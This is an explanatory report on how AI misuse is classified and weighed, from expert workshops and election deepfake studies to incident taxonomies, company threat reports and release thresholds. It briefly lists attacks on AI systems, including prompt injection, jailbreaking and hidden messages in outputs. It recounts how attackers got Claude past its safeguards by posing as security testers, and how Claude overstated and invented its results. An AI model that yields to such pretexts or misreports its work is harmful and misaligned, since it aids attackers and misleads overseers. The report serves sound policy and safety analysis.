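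They assess every option for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact. Unlike the UCL organisers, they keep the four assessments separate, so a reader who cares most about concentrated power, for example, can weigh them differently. Restrictions on access are technically easy but socially difficult, because each developer has an incentive to be less strict than its rivals. These restrictions also help only while the restricted models are clearly better for propaganda than the ones anyone can download.

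The stages depend on each other more than the table shows. To trace a suspicious post, a platform could ask the developer whether its model wrote the text, but the developer can answer only if it kept a record of the model's outputs. It can't record the outputs of copies running on other people's computers, so a developer that publishes weights also gives up this defence at the dissemination stage.

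### What defenders saw in Taiwan and India

The 2024 elections were a partial test of what experts had expected. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around its January election and 37 in India just after its general election results. In both places they interviewed "defenders", such as fact-checkers and journalists. In India they also interviewed people who made political content, including influencers and campaign consultants.

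Defenders had expected people to use generative AI mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw relatively few. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher recalled that everybody had expected a "scorched earth future", whereas in India the main uses turned out to be reaching voters and making political memes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

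| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the candidate | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a comic film scene | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

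Defenders had prepared only for the case in the bottom right cell. In Taiwan, organisations had trained the public to spot signs of AI, and in India, news outlets and fact-checkers had formed units to analyse deepfakes. Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" drew attention towards deception and away from everything else. Their Indian interviewees often wanted people to notice the AI, because an obvious fake was less likely to lead to a defamation case or a ruined reputation. One consultant said his team had deliberately made an image more cartoonish, and that the message still got across.

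The defenders' forecast was probably better than this suggests. According to Daepp and colleagues, the defenders' preparations did some good, so the forecast may have been wrong partly because they acted on it. The study also relied on interviews and did not count the content, so it would have missed any fake that fooled everyone. Because the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, the evidence on motives comes mostly from India.

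The 2021 workshop's predictions hold up quite well in the comparison. An Indian influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions in a campaign so that fact-checkers wouldn't notice it was coordinated, which is very close to what Goldstein and colleagues had predicted about copied text. They had chosen to study text partly because other researchers had paid more attention to fake images and video. But their definition of an influence operation requires concealment or deception, so it excludes a campaign that openly posts a cartoonish AI picture of its own candidate. It would also exclude much of what people saw in India.

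The UCL ranking has a different problem. It put fake videos of politicians in the same category as calls that imitate a relative to get money, but Daepp and colleagues found that scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes had spread widely while political deepfakes had not. They argue that influencers and campaigns hold back because they fear prosecution and have reputations to protect, while scammers are already breaking the law and lose little by using AI. The UCL criteria covered whether a criminal could commit a crime and what they would gain, but did not separately cover what they stood to lose.

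### Who is in the room, and what they know

All of these judgements depend on who makes them. The UCL delegates came from academia, government and business, and the article mentions nobody who spoke for victims. A charity that works with stalking victims might well have disputed that harm to one person is low harm. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, since several of them worked for AI developers and they didn't represent many of the communities that propaganda might affect. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who chaired the 2017 Oxford workshop, also took part in the 2021 one, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the workshops had shared no participants.

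Discussion can create agreement that wasn't there before. Each UCL group handed in a single set of grids, so the results don't show whether any delegate gave way to a confident colleague. They record disagreement only between groups, and there were just five or six groups (the article gives both numbers). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure designed to avoid this problem. Each expert first makes private estimates and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its largest disagreements, but members don't have to change their answers or reach a consensus.

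Private answers also reveal mistakes that would probably be lost in the joint answer from a group exercise with sticky notes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports on a panel that estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. One expert apparently ignored the baseline they had been given and gave a figure one-third as large. Another gave the same estimates whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

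Current events, including anxiety about election interference, also clearly shaped the UCL rankings, according to Caldwell and colleagues. The delegates met after a series of terrorist attacks with vehicles in European cities, and during the workshop news broke of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI thought might be too dangerous to release. The paper gives no estimate of how much these events affected the rankings, and it would be hard to find out without repeating the exercise when the news was quieter.

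Police officers and employees of social media companies see cases that never become public, which is a reason to consult them. A good workshop can draw on that knowledge without exposing the details, but readers then have to take the result on trust. Even the organisers may not know what the experts based it on. The UCL team kept no systematic record of the discussions and reported delegates' views from its own impressions. Secrecy also limits what the experts know. The delegates rated military robots as potentially very harmful but knew little about what the machines could do.

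### A survey of 272 experts

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), deals with several of these problems. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, including accidents and social effects as well as misuse. Experts rated the severity of the risks in their own field on a scale from 1 to 5, with fixed definitions for each level. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

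The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% on average (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming that governments and companies added no new measures against AI risks. The estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average. In a large panel, it can be fairly narrow even when individual experts disagree a lot. Their disagreement was clearer when all the experts chose their three biggest concerns from the full list. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The top five risks by severity have average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so their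 exact order means almost nothing.

The probabilities also depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. They mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. They describe their own figures as a summary of what experts believe, which seems right. A policymaker can use the figures to learn which risks worry specialists, but shouldn't put the 21% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate.

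### Threats with no record to consult

The best argument for asking experts is that some threats can't be assessed any other way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues this about biological weapons. A panel on cyberattacks can start from decades of breach reports and lists of known software flaws. Biology has no comparable database of attacks, and building one would require more attacks to happen first. Most of the scenarios that developers test are hypothetical too, so expert panels are the critical source of estimates of how much AI would help an attacker.

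This defence justifies asking experts, but their answers may still be wrong. The choice of panel also matters more when there may be no outside evidence to correct a bad panel's answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends including biosecurity experts who can interpret a model's test results, biological weapons specialists who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work on biodefence. It also recommends training participants to judge how confident they should be.

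Such panels are hard to assemble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that few people understand both AI development and a particular field of risk, and that formal elicitation is expensive. Participants discussed using language models to simulate experts, to supplement or even replace real ones. They found it promising that simulated estimates had correlated closely with those of real experts or with known answers. A match with known answers is more reassuring, because a model that has merely learned to agree with human experts will probably share their mistakes.

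For fraud and propaganda, the case for relying on expert rankings out of necessity is weaker than it was in 2019 or 2021. People now misuse generative AI in these ways every day, and the police, AI companies and online platforms can count some of the cases. Experts can still help judge what those counts miss and what criminals might try next, but their rankings can now be checked against recorded cases.

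## Google DeepMind's taxonomy of reported incidents, and what companies see

In *Generative AI Misuse*, an early collection of recorded cases, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy from 191 cases that the press and other online sources reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The six researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's Jigsaw unit and Google.org. AI companies have since published a different kind of evidence, from watching their own customers.

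### From press reports to categories

Marchal and colleagues took their first categories from earlier research on malicious uses and revised them as they went along. They found cases by using a proprietary "social listening" tool, which scanned social media, blogs and news sites for signs of abuse, and by searching for articles by hand. Two authors independently read each report and identified the tactics in it, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The paper doesn't report how often the two disagreed, so it's hard to tell whether another team would code the cases the same way.

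Google DeepMind's taxonomy defines misuse fairly broadly. It covers attacks on AI systems and deliberate uses of generative AI that may lead to harm, even if the user doesn't intend any. It excludes accidents. The sample therefore includes a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website with invented positive news stories, and activists who recreated the voices of school shooting victims to argue for gun control.

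The taxonomy mainly divides misuse into exploiting what a system can do and attacking the system itself. Asking an image generator for a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon is exploitation, and corrupting the generator's training data is an attack. Developers can try to repair the flaws that attackers use, but they can do less to prevent the fake photograph because it depends on realism, which they are trying to improve.

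Marchal and colleagues recorded ten tactics that exploit a system's abilities.

| Tactic | What people do | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Pose as a real person and act in their name | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automate work or spread content in bulk | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | Run invented online personas | 31 |
| Falsification | Fabricate evidence, such as documents or news photographs | 29 |
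| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Make sexual images of a real adult | 22 |
| Appropriated likeness | Use or alter a real person's appearance | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Use someone's work without permission | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Make sexual images of children | 9 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailor content to particular people | 5 |
| Counterfeit | Pass off an imitation of a work or brand as genuine | 3 |

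Sexual images have their own categories, regardless of the technique used to make them, because they cause distinctive harm and developers generally forbid them for any use.

Attacks on AI systems account for another 30 records, under nine tactics. Six of the tactics target the model. In prompt injection, which makes up 11 of the 30 records, the attacker manipulates the text a model receives so that the model does something unauthorised. Jailbreaking bypasses a model's safeguards, and model extraction reveals its design or parameters. Adversarial inputs contain small changes that cause errors, and steganography hides messages in a model's output. Model diversion repurposes a model, often an open one, in a way its developer didn't intend. The other three tactics target training data, by corrupting it, stealing it or searching it for private information.

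Researchers testing for weaknesses were responsible for 28 of the 30 incidents. The other two involved a tool that lets artists spoil their images for anyone who trains a model on them, and FreedomGPT, an uncensored chatbot.

### Coding one robocall

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a copy of President Joe Biden's voice, apparently meant to stop them voting in the state's primary. Under the scheme, a reader would code the case like this:

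1. Somebody used AI deliberately and the calls could do harm, so the case is misuse and not an accident.
2. The voice software did what its makers designed it to do, so the caller exploited an ability and didn't attack a system.
3. Biden is a real person and the calls spoke for him, so the tactic is impersonation. A fake photograph of him asleep at a rally would be appropriated likeness.
4. The medium is audio.
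5. The main goal is opinion manipulation. Each case gets one goal, even if it involves several tactics.
6. The strategy, which is the researchers' term for a recurring combination of goal, tactic and target, is voter suppression.

The third step takes some judgement, because Marchal and colleagues describe impersonation as acting in real time, and a recorded call doesn't respond to the listener. The fifth step gives an odd result, because they class opinion manipulation, like parody, as "not inherently adversarial", but fraud and harassment as adversarial. That label suits a campaign advert but not an attempt to keep people from voting, which a legislator who counted only the adversarial goals would miss.

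The published tables also don't show whether people used hosted services or downloaded models, which is what a developer would most need to know before a release.

### Goals, media and skill

Opinion manipulation was the most common goal, followed by making money and then fraud. Marchal and colleagues present the percentages as shares of cases, but they calculated them from the 249 recorded tactics, so a campaign that combined invented personas with automated posting counts twice. Their figures also include research, which hardly belongs in a count of harmful uses, so the last column recalculates the percentages without it.

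| Goal | Tactics recorded | Share of all | Share without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 27% | 31% |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20% | 24% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% | 21% |
| Research | 37 | 15% | – |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% | 8% |
| Reach (a bigger audience) | 9 | 4% | 4% |
| All others | 25 | 10% | 12% |

Much of the "monetisation" category was content farming, where people produce articles or books cheaply and in bulk for advertising or sales revenue. The category also includes selling sexual deepfakes of celebrities and charging to "undress" people in photographs. In the harassment cases that involved intimate imagery, all the victims were women or girls, and some were high school students.

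For tactics that exploit a system's abilities, images made up 33% of the media recorded, text 30%, audio 20% and video 17%. For impersonation, however, audio or video accounted for 49 of the 56 entries.

Marchal and colleagues conclude that most misuse needed little technical skill. Almost nine in ten recorded tactics exploited easy-to-use AI capabilities, and many, such as forgery, are much older than AI. The damage could still be large, as when a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of several colleagues. The conclusion is probably right about the cases in the sample, although the published tables don't rate the skill each one took. It is less certain for misuse in general, because skilled attackers are better at staying out of the news.

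### What the press and incident databases miss

Propaganda has to reach the public to work, so reporters can find it. A romance scam can succeed without anyone but the victim noticing, and the victim may be too ashamed to tell anybody. Companies often have reasons to keep an attack quiet, and a government that monitors dissidents has no reason to announce it. These differences could partly explain why opinion manipulation is the most commonly reported goal. Surveillance is on the researchers' list of 16 goals but doesn't appear in their table of counts, and only three recorded tactics served cyberattacks.

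Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour sensational stories and that covert attacks may be missing. Their manual search terms may have added to the problem. They included "deepfake" and broader words such as "attack" and "malicious", but not "phishing", "malware" or "fraud".

Incident databases have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database collects cases from the media, academic papers and government investigations, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to a count quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FBI received about 16 times as many AI-linked complaints in 2025 alone. Part of the difference arises because the database's editors can treat an event that closely resembles an earlier one as a variant of it. This is sensible for studying how systems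 fail, but it can make a common fraud look rare.

Databases also differ in what they count. The OECD's monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, and another collection, AIAAIC, includes controversies, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats whether a near miss is an incident as an open question. A rise in one database's total could mean more misuse, more press interest or a change in its rules for what to count.

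Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, tested nine categories on 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%) and unreliable outputs, such as invented facts, for 36 (27%). Every incident fitted a category, which Huwyler treats as support for the taxonomy, but this would be an easy test to pass with such broad categories.

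Misuse alone covers deepfakes, disinformation, jailbreaking and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. It would be more informative to know whether two people working separately would put each incident in the same category.

Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, while the results put misuse first. Even if the 61% is right, it doesn't show that misuse has grown since 2024, because Marchal and colleagues excluded accidents from their count. The FBI's figures for 2025 measure money lost to crime, so they would not normally include a misleading campaign video.

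### What developers see on their own platforms

A company that hosts a model can examine requests that journalists never see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of cases involved systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Marchal and colleagues found only one case of model extraction, by researchers, but Google (2026) reported in February that private companies around the world were frequently attempting it on its models.

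These reports can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found and "aren't typical misuse". A company also sees only part of an operation. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a propaganda group, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

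Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view than most because it draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for victims. Its reports have become more alarming, though not steadily. In November 2025, the group announced that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malware that changes its behaviour with the help of AI. Three months later, it again focused mainly on productivity gains. By September 2026, it was describing a move from basic prompting to more autonomous operations, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. In the title of its November 2026 report, the group says that such activity has crossed "a significant threshold".

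The trend is probably real, since Anthropic reports it too. But each report covers selected cases, so the emphasis can change even if attackers' usual behavior doesn't. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which accompanied the November report, also promotes the company's own AI security product.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The best-known case from a company report is one that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke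 into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect similar attacks.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

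In the 2024 taxonomy, this would be jailbreaking combined with scaling, in pursuit of a cyberattack. Those labels are accurate, but they would also fit someone who tricked a chatbot into writing a few lines of malicious code. They don't show that the model itself carried out most of the operation. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding actions by AI agents as a third layer, alongside harmful content and attacks on models.

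Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The company didn't name the victims or publish its logs, and it gave little evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It also left out indicators of compromise, the traces that other organisations use to search their own networks for the same intruder. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised that omission and thought existing defences would probably catch the attackers' tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested Anthropic was trying to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

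According to Anthropic's report, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The company described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false claims also make the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret, because some of the work Claude did was useless.

Claude can do a large share of the work in an attack without making the attacker much more capable. A state-sponsored group can hire skilled hackers, so Claude may mainly have saved it labour. A large gain in ability is more plausible for people with fewer resources. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. One of these individuals was a politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI services. Anthropic thinks this hacker's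 campaign against several victims would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

That report also answers some of the earlier criticism. For a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, Anthropic names the malware and provides indicators of compromise. Microsoft had independently described some of the same methods in July 2026. This is good evidence that the attacks happened, but Microsoft's account doesn't settle how much Claude contributed.

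### Frequency, severity and added ability

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the most severe it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. AI may therefore have added little to the campaign, even though the campaign was severe.

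| Source | Frequency | Severity | Added ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press sample | Which kinds of misuse reporters noticed | Losses in individual cases | Very little, without a comparison to similar acts done without AI |
| Incident database | A minimum number of publicly known events | Harm as alleged in the original reports | Little, unless an investigator reconstructed the AI's role |
| Company threat report | Examples, with no rate | Sometimes detailed, but often impossible to check | What the AI did at each step, plus the company's estimate of the difference it made |

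Anthropic judges how much Claude added to an attacker's ability by looking at speed, scale and depth. These are reasonable measures, but Anthropic has to estimate what the attacker would have managed without Claude, which it can't learn from a log of requests. Experiments are better suited to measuring the difference, because researchers can give the same task to people with and without the model.

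Companies could do much more to measure how often each kind of misuse occurs. They know roughly how many accounts they have, so they could review a random sample by the same rules every few months and publish the rates. Marchal and colleagues recommend pooling anonymised data across the industry, as American aviation does with safety reports. But even a complete pool would cover only hosted services, so the reported rate could fall just because the most determined misusers had switched to open-weight models.

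## From categories to release rules: merged lists, the international report and the EU code

Some categories of harmful use are now covered by rules that can delay or prevent a release, though categorizing a use doesn't by itself oblige a developer to act. Most of these rules are in company policies, which laws in Europe and California now partly back up. The rules cover biological weapons and, less consistently, cyberattacks, but almost entirely leave out fraud and sexual imagery, where the harm is much better documented.

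### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024, researchers, companies and governments had published dozens of lists of AI risks, often using the same word for different problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) merged the lists into one database, which is available on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) website.

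Their searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended another 31 that qualified, bringing the total to 74. The team copied the categories and subcategories of risk from these documents, keeping the original wording where it could.

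To sort the risks, the researchers took an existing taxonomy, tried to place every risk in it, and changed it where risks didn't fit. They did this twice, with different starting points. The resulting causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Fraud with a cloned voice would be human, intentional and post-deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domain for malicious actors and misuse has three:

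- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
- cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which includes making humiliating or sexual imagery

Fraud is subdomain 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), so it is safer to cite the subdomains by name.

These subdomains are too coarse to guide a release. Malware and biological weapons share one, although a developer would need different tests for them. Sexual images of adults come under fraud, while child sexual abuse material is in another domain, as an example of toxic content. Attacks on AI systems are in the privacy and security domain, although Google DeepMind's taxonomy of reported incidents counts them as misuse.

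The first version of the database, released in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The fourth, released in December 2025, holds 1,725 from 74 documents. The total rose because the team added documents, so the increase isn't evidence that AI became more dangerous.

A merged list is most useful as a checklist that developers can use to find what their own risk assessments have left out. The documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% discussed risks from interactions between AI systems.

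The list doesn't capture likelihood or severity, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which risks deserve the most attention. The number of entries for a risk depends on how often framework writers mention it, and they may well borrow from each other. It also depends on the search rules, which excluded documents about a single category of risk. A detailed study of fraud would therefore add no entries, however many victims it described. The team also hasn't formally tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts to try to supply the missing estimates of severity, using the same 24 subdomains.

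### What the international report says about evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers fewer risks and discusses the evidence for each in more detail. The series began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an expert panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries include China and India but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

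The panel gives technical feedback but doesn't endorse any policy, and the writers decide what to change. This review is much more thorough than the one the expert workshops of 2017 to 2021 received, though it can't fill gaps in the research that the report summarises.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. Four of its topics concern malicious use.

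| Topic | What the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | People use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and the harm is well documented | How common and how severe it is, because systematic data are scarce |
| Influence and manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content | How far the experimental results carry over to real campaigns |
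| Cyberattacks | AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical risks | Several companies could not rule out in testing that their models would meaningfully help novices | How far the need for materials and practical skill still holds novices back |

Criminal content has identifiable victims, while the main evidence on biological weapons is that companies could not rule out a risk. Yet this weaker evidence led several companies to add safeguards before releasing models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. For biological weapons, conclusive evidence could be an attack, so it makes sense to act on less.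 But the report makes no policy recommendations and leaves open which of the four topics should be able to delay a release.

### How companies turn a category into a threshold

Companies decide whether to release a model using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their rules require extra safeguards or prohibit release. A developer works out how a model could lead to severe harm and which abilities that would require. It then tests the model for those abilities and, if the model has them, must have adequate safeguards in place before release.

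OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company selects its categories. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
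- **Net new:** the same outcome wasn't possible with the tools of, for example, 2021, at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it from following.

The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then has to put safeguards in place before release. A Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal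 advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight.

Voice fraud would probably fail this selection on severity, because even a large fraud is tiny compared with hundreds of billions of dollars, and banks can sometimes freeze or recover the money. It is plausible, though, and a developer can measure how well a model imitates a speaker. It might also be net new, since AI has made convincing impersonation much cheaper.

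Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has misuse thresholds for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It marks the manipulation threshold as exploratory. The April 2026 version also introduced a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. So far, CBRN weapons are the only misuse category with a tracked capability level.

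If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google can release it only after judging that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, and whether other companies' public models already offer the same ability with weaker protection. It also considers how often people have attempted similar misuse, but this matters mainly for categories already listed because of their severity. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

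Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower. In the version that took effect in July, the two thresholds specifically about misuse concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training produce known types of weapon, and the other if it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The remaining thresholds cover misaligned systems and automated research. A developer can also hold a model back for reasons outside its thresholds. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability, although cyberattacks have no threshold of their own.

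Anthropic's thresholds also have less automatic force than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That concern is reasonable, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to predict what would stop a release. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

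### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models it treats as carrying systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter names four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories have to assess all four, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and withhold any model that exceeds it. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Sexual imagery could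 count as one of these, depending largely on each company's own analysis.

The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

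- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The oversight condition excludes a lot of misuse. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model falls outside the second item, however much damage it does. The fraud that took almost €1 million from Massimo Moratti would also be excluded, because the loss was far below the financial limit and the fraudsters made the calls themselves. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, so a small, specialised voice-cloning tool would be exempt.

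SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's own release rule enforceable, but the company still writes the rule, because SB 53 doesn't set a threshold above which it must withhold a model. According to GovAI, earlier company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU rules, which may help explain why the categories are so similar.

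The table compares how the documents treat five kinds of misuse. The company columns refer to the three frameworks described above.

| Misuse | MIT repository | International report | EU code | SB 53 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Listed | Covered | Not specified | Only theft or extortion by a model without oversight, above the harm limit | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
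| Sexual imagery | Listed, in two domains | Covered | Not specified | Not included | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Influence | Listed | Covered | Specified, as harmful manipulation | Not included | No threshold since April 2025 | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Covered | Specified | Only without human oversight, above the harm limit | Two thresholds | No separate threshold | One threshold |
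| Biological weapons | Listed | Covered | Specified | Included, above the harm limit | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two CBRN thresholds, one for less severe harm |

Biological weapons are the only category that every document covers without a condition about human oversight. Influence is the most contested category, and OpenAI has changed its position on it.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

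OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. At the time, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so a sufficiently persuasive model could have been held back. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion.

The April 2025 version of the framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

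The five criteria suggest why persuasion no longer qualified. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes somebody's mind, but connecting that result to a disaster with thousands of deaths is much harder. Propagandists also persuaded people long before 2021. And false beliefs usually spread slowly enough for journalists, opponents and platforms to respond, so the harm is rarely instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

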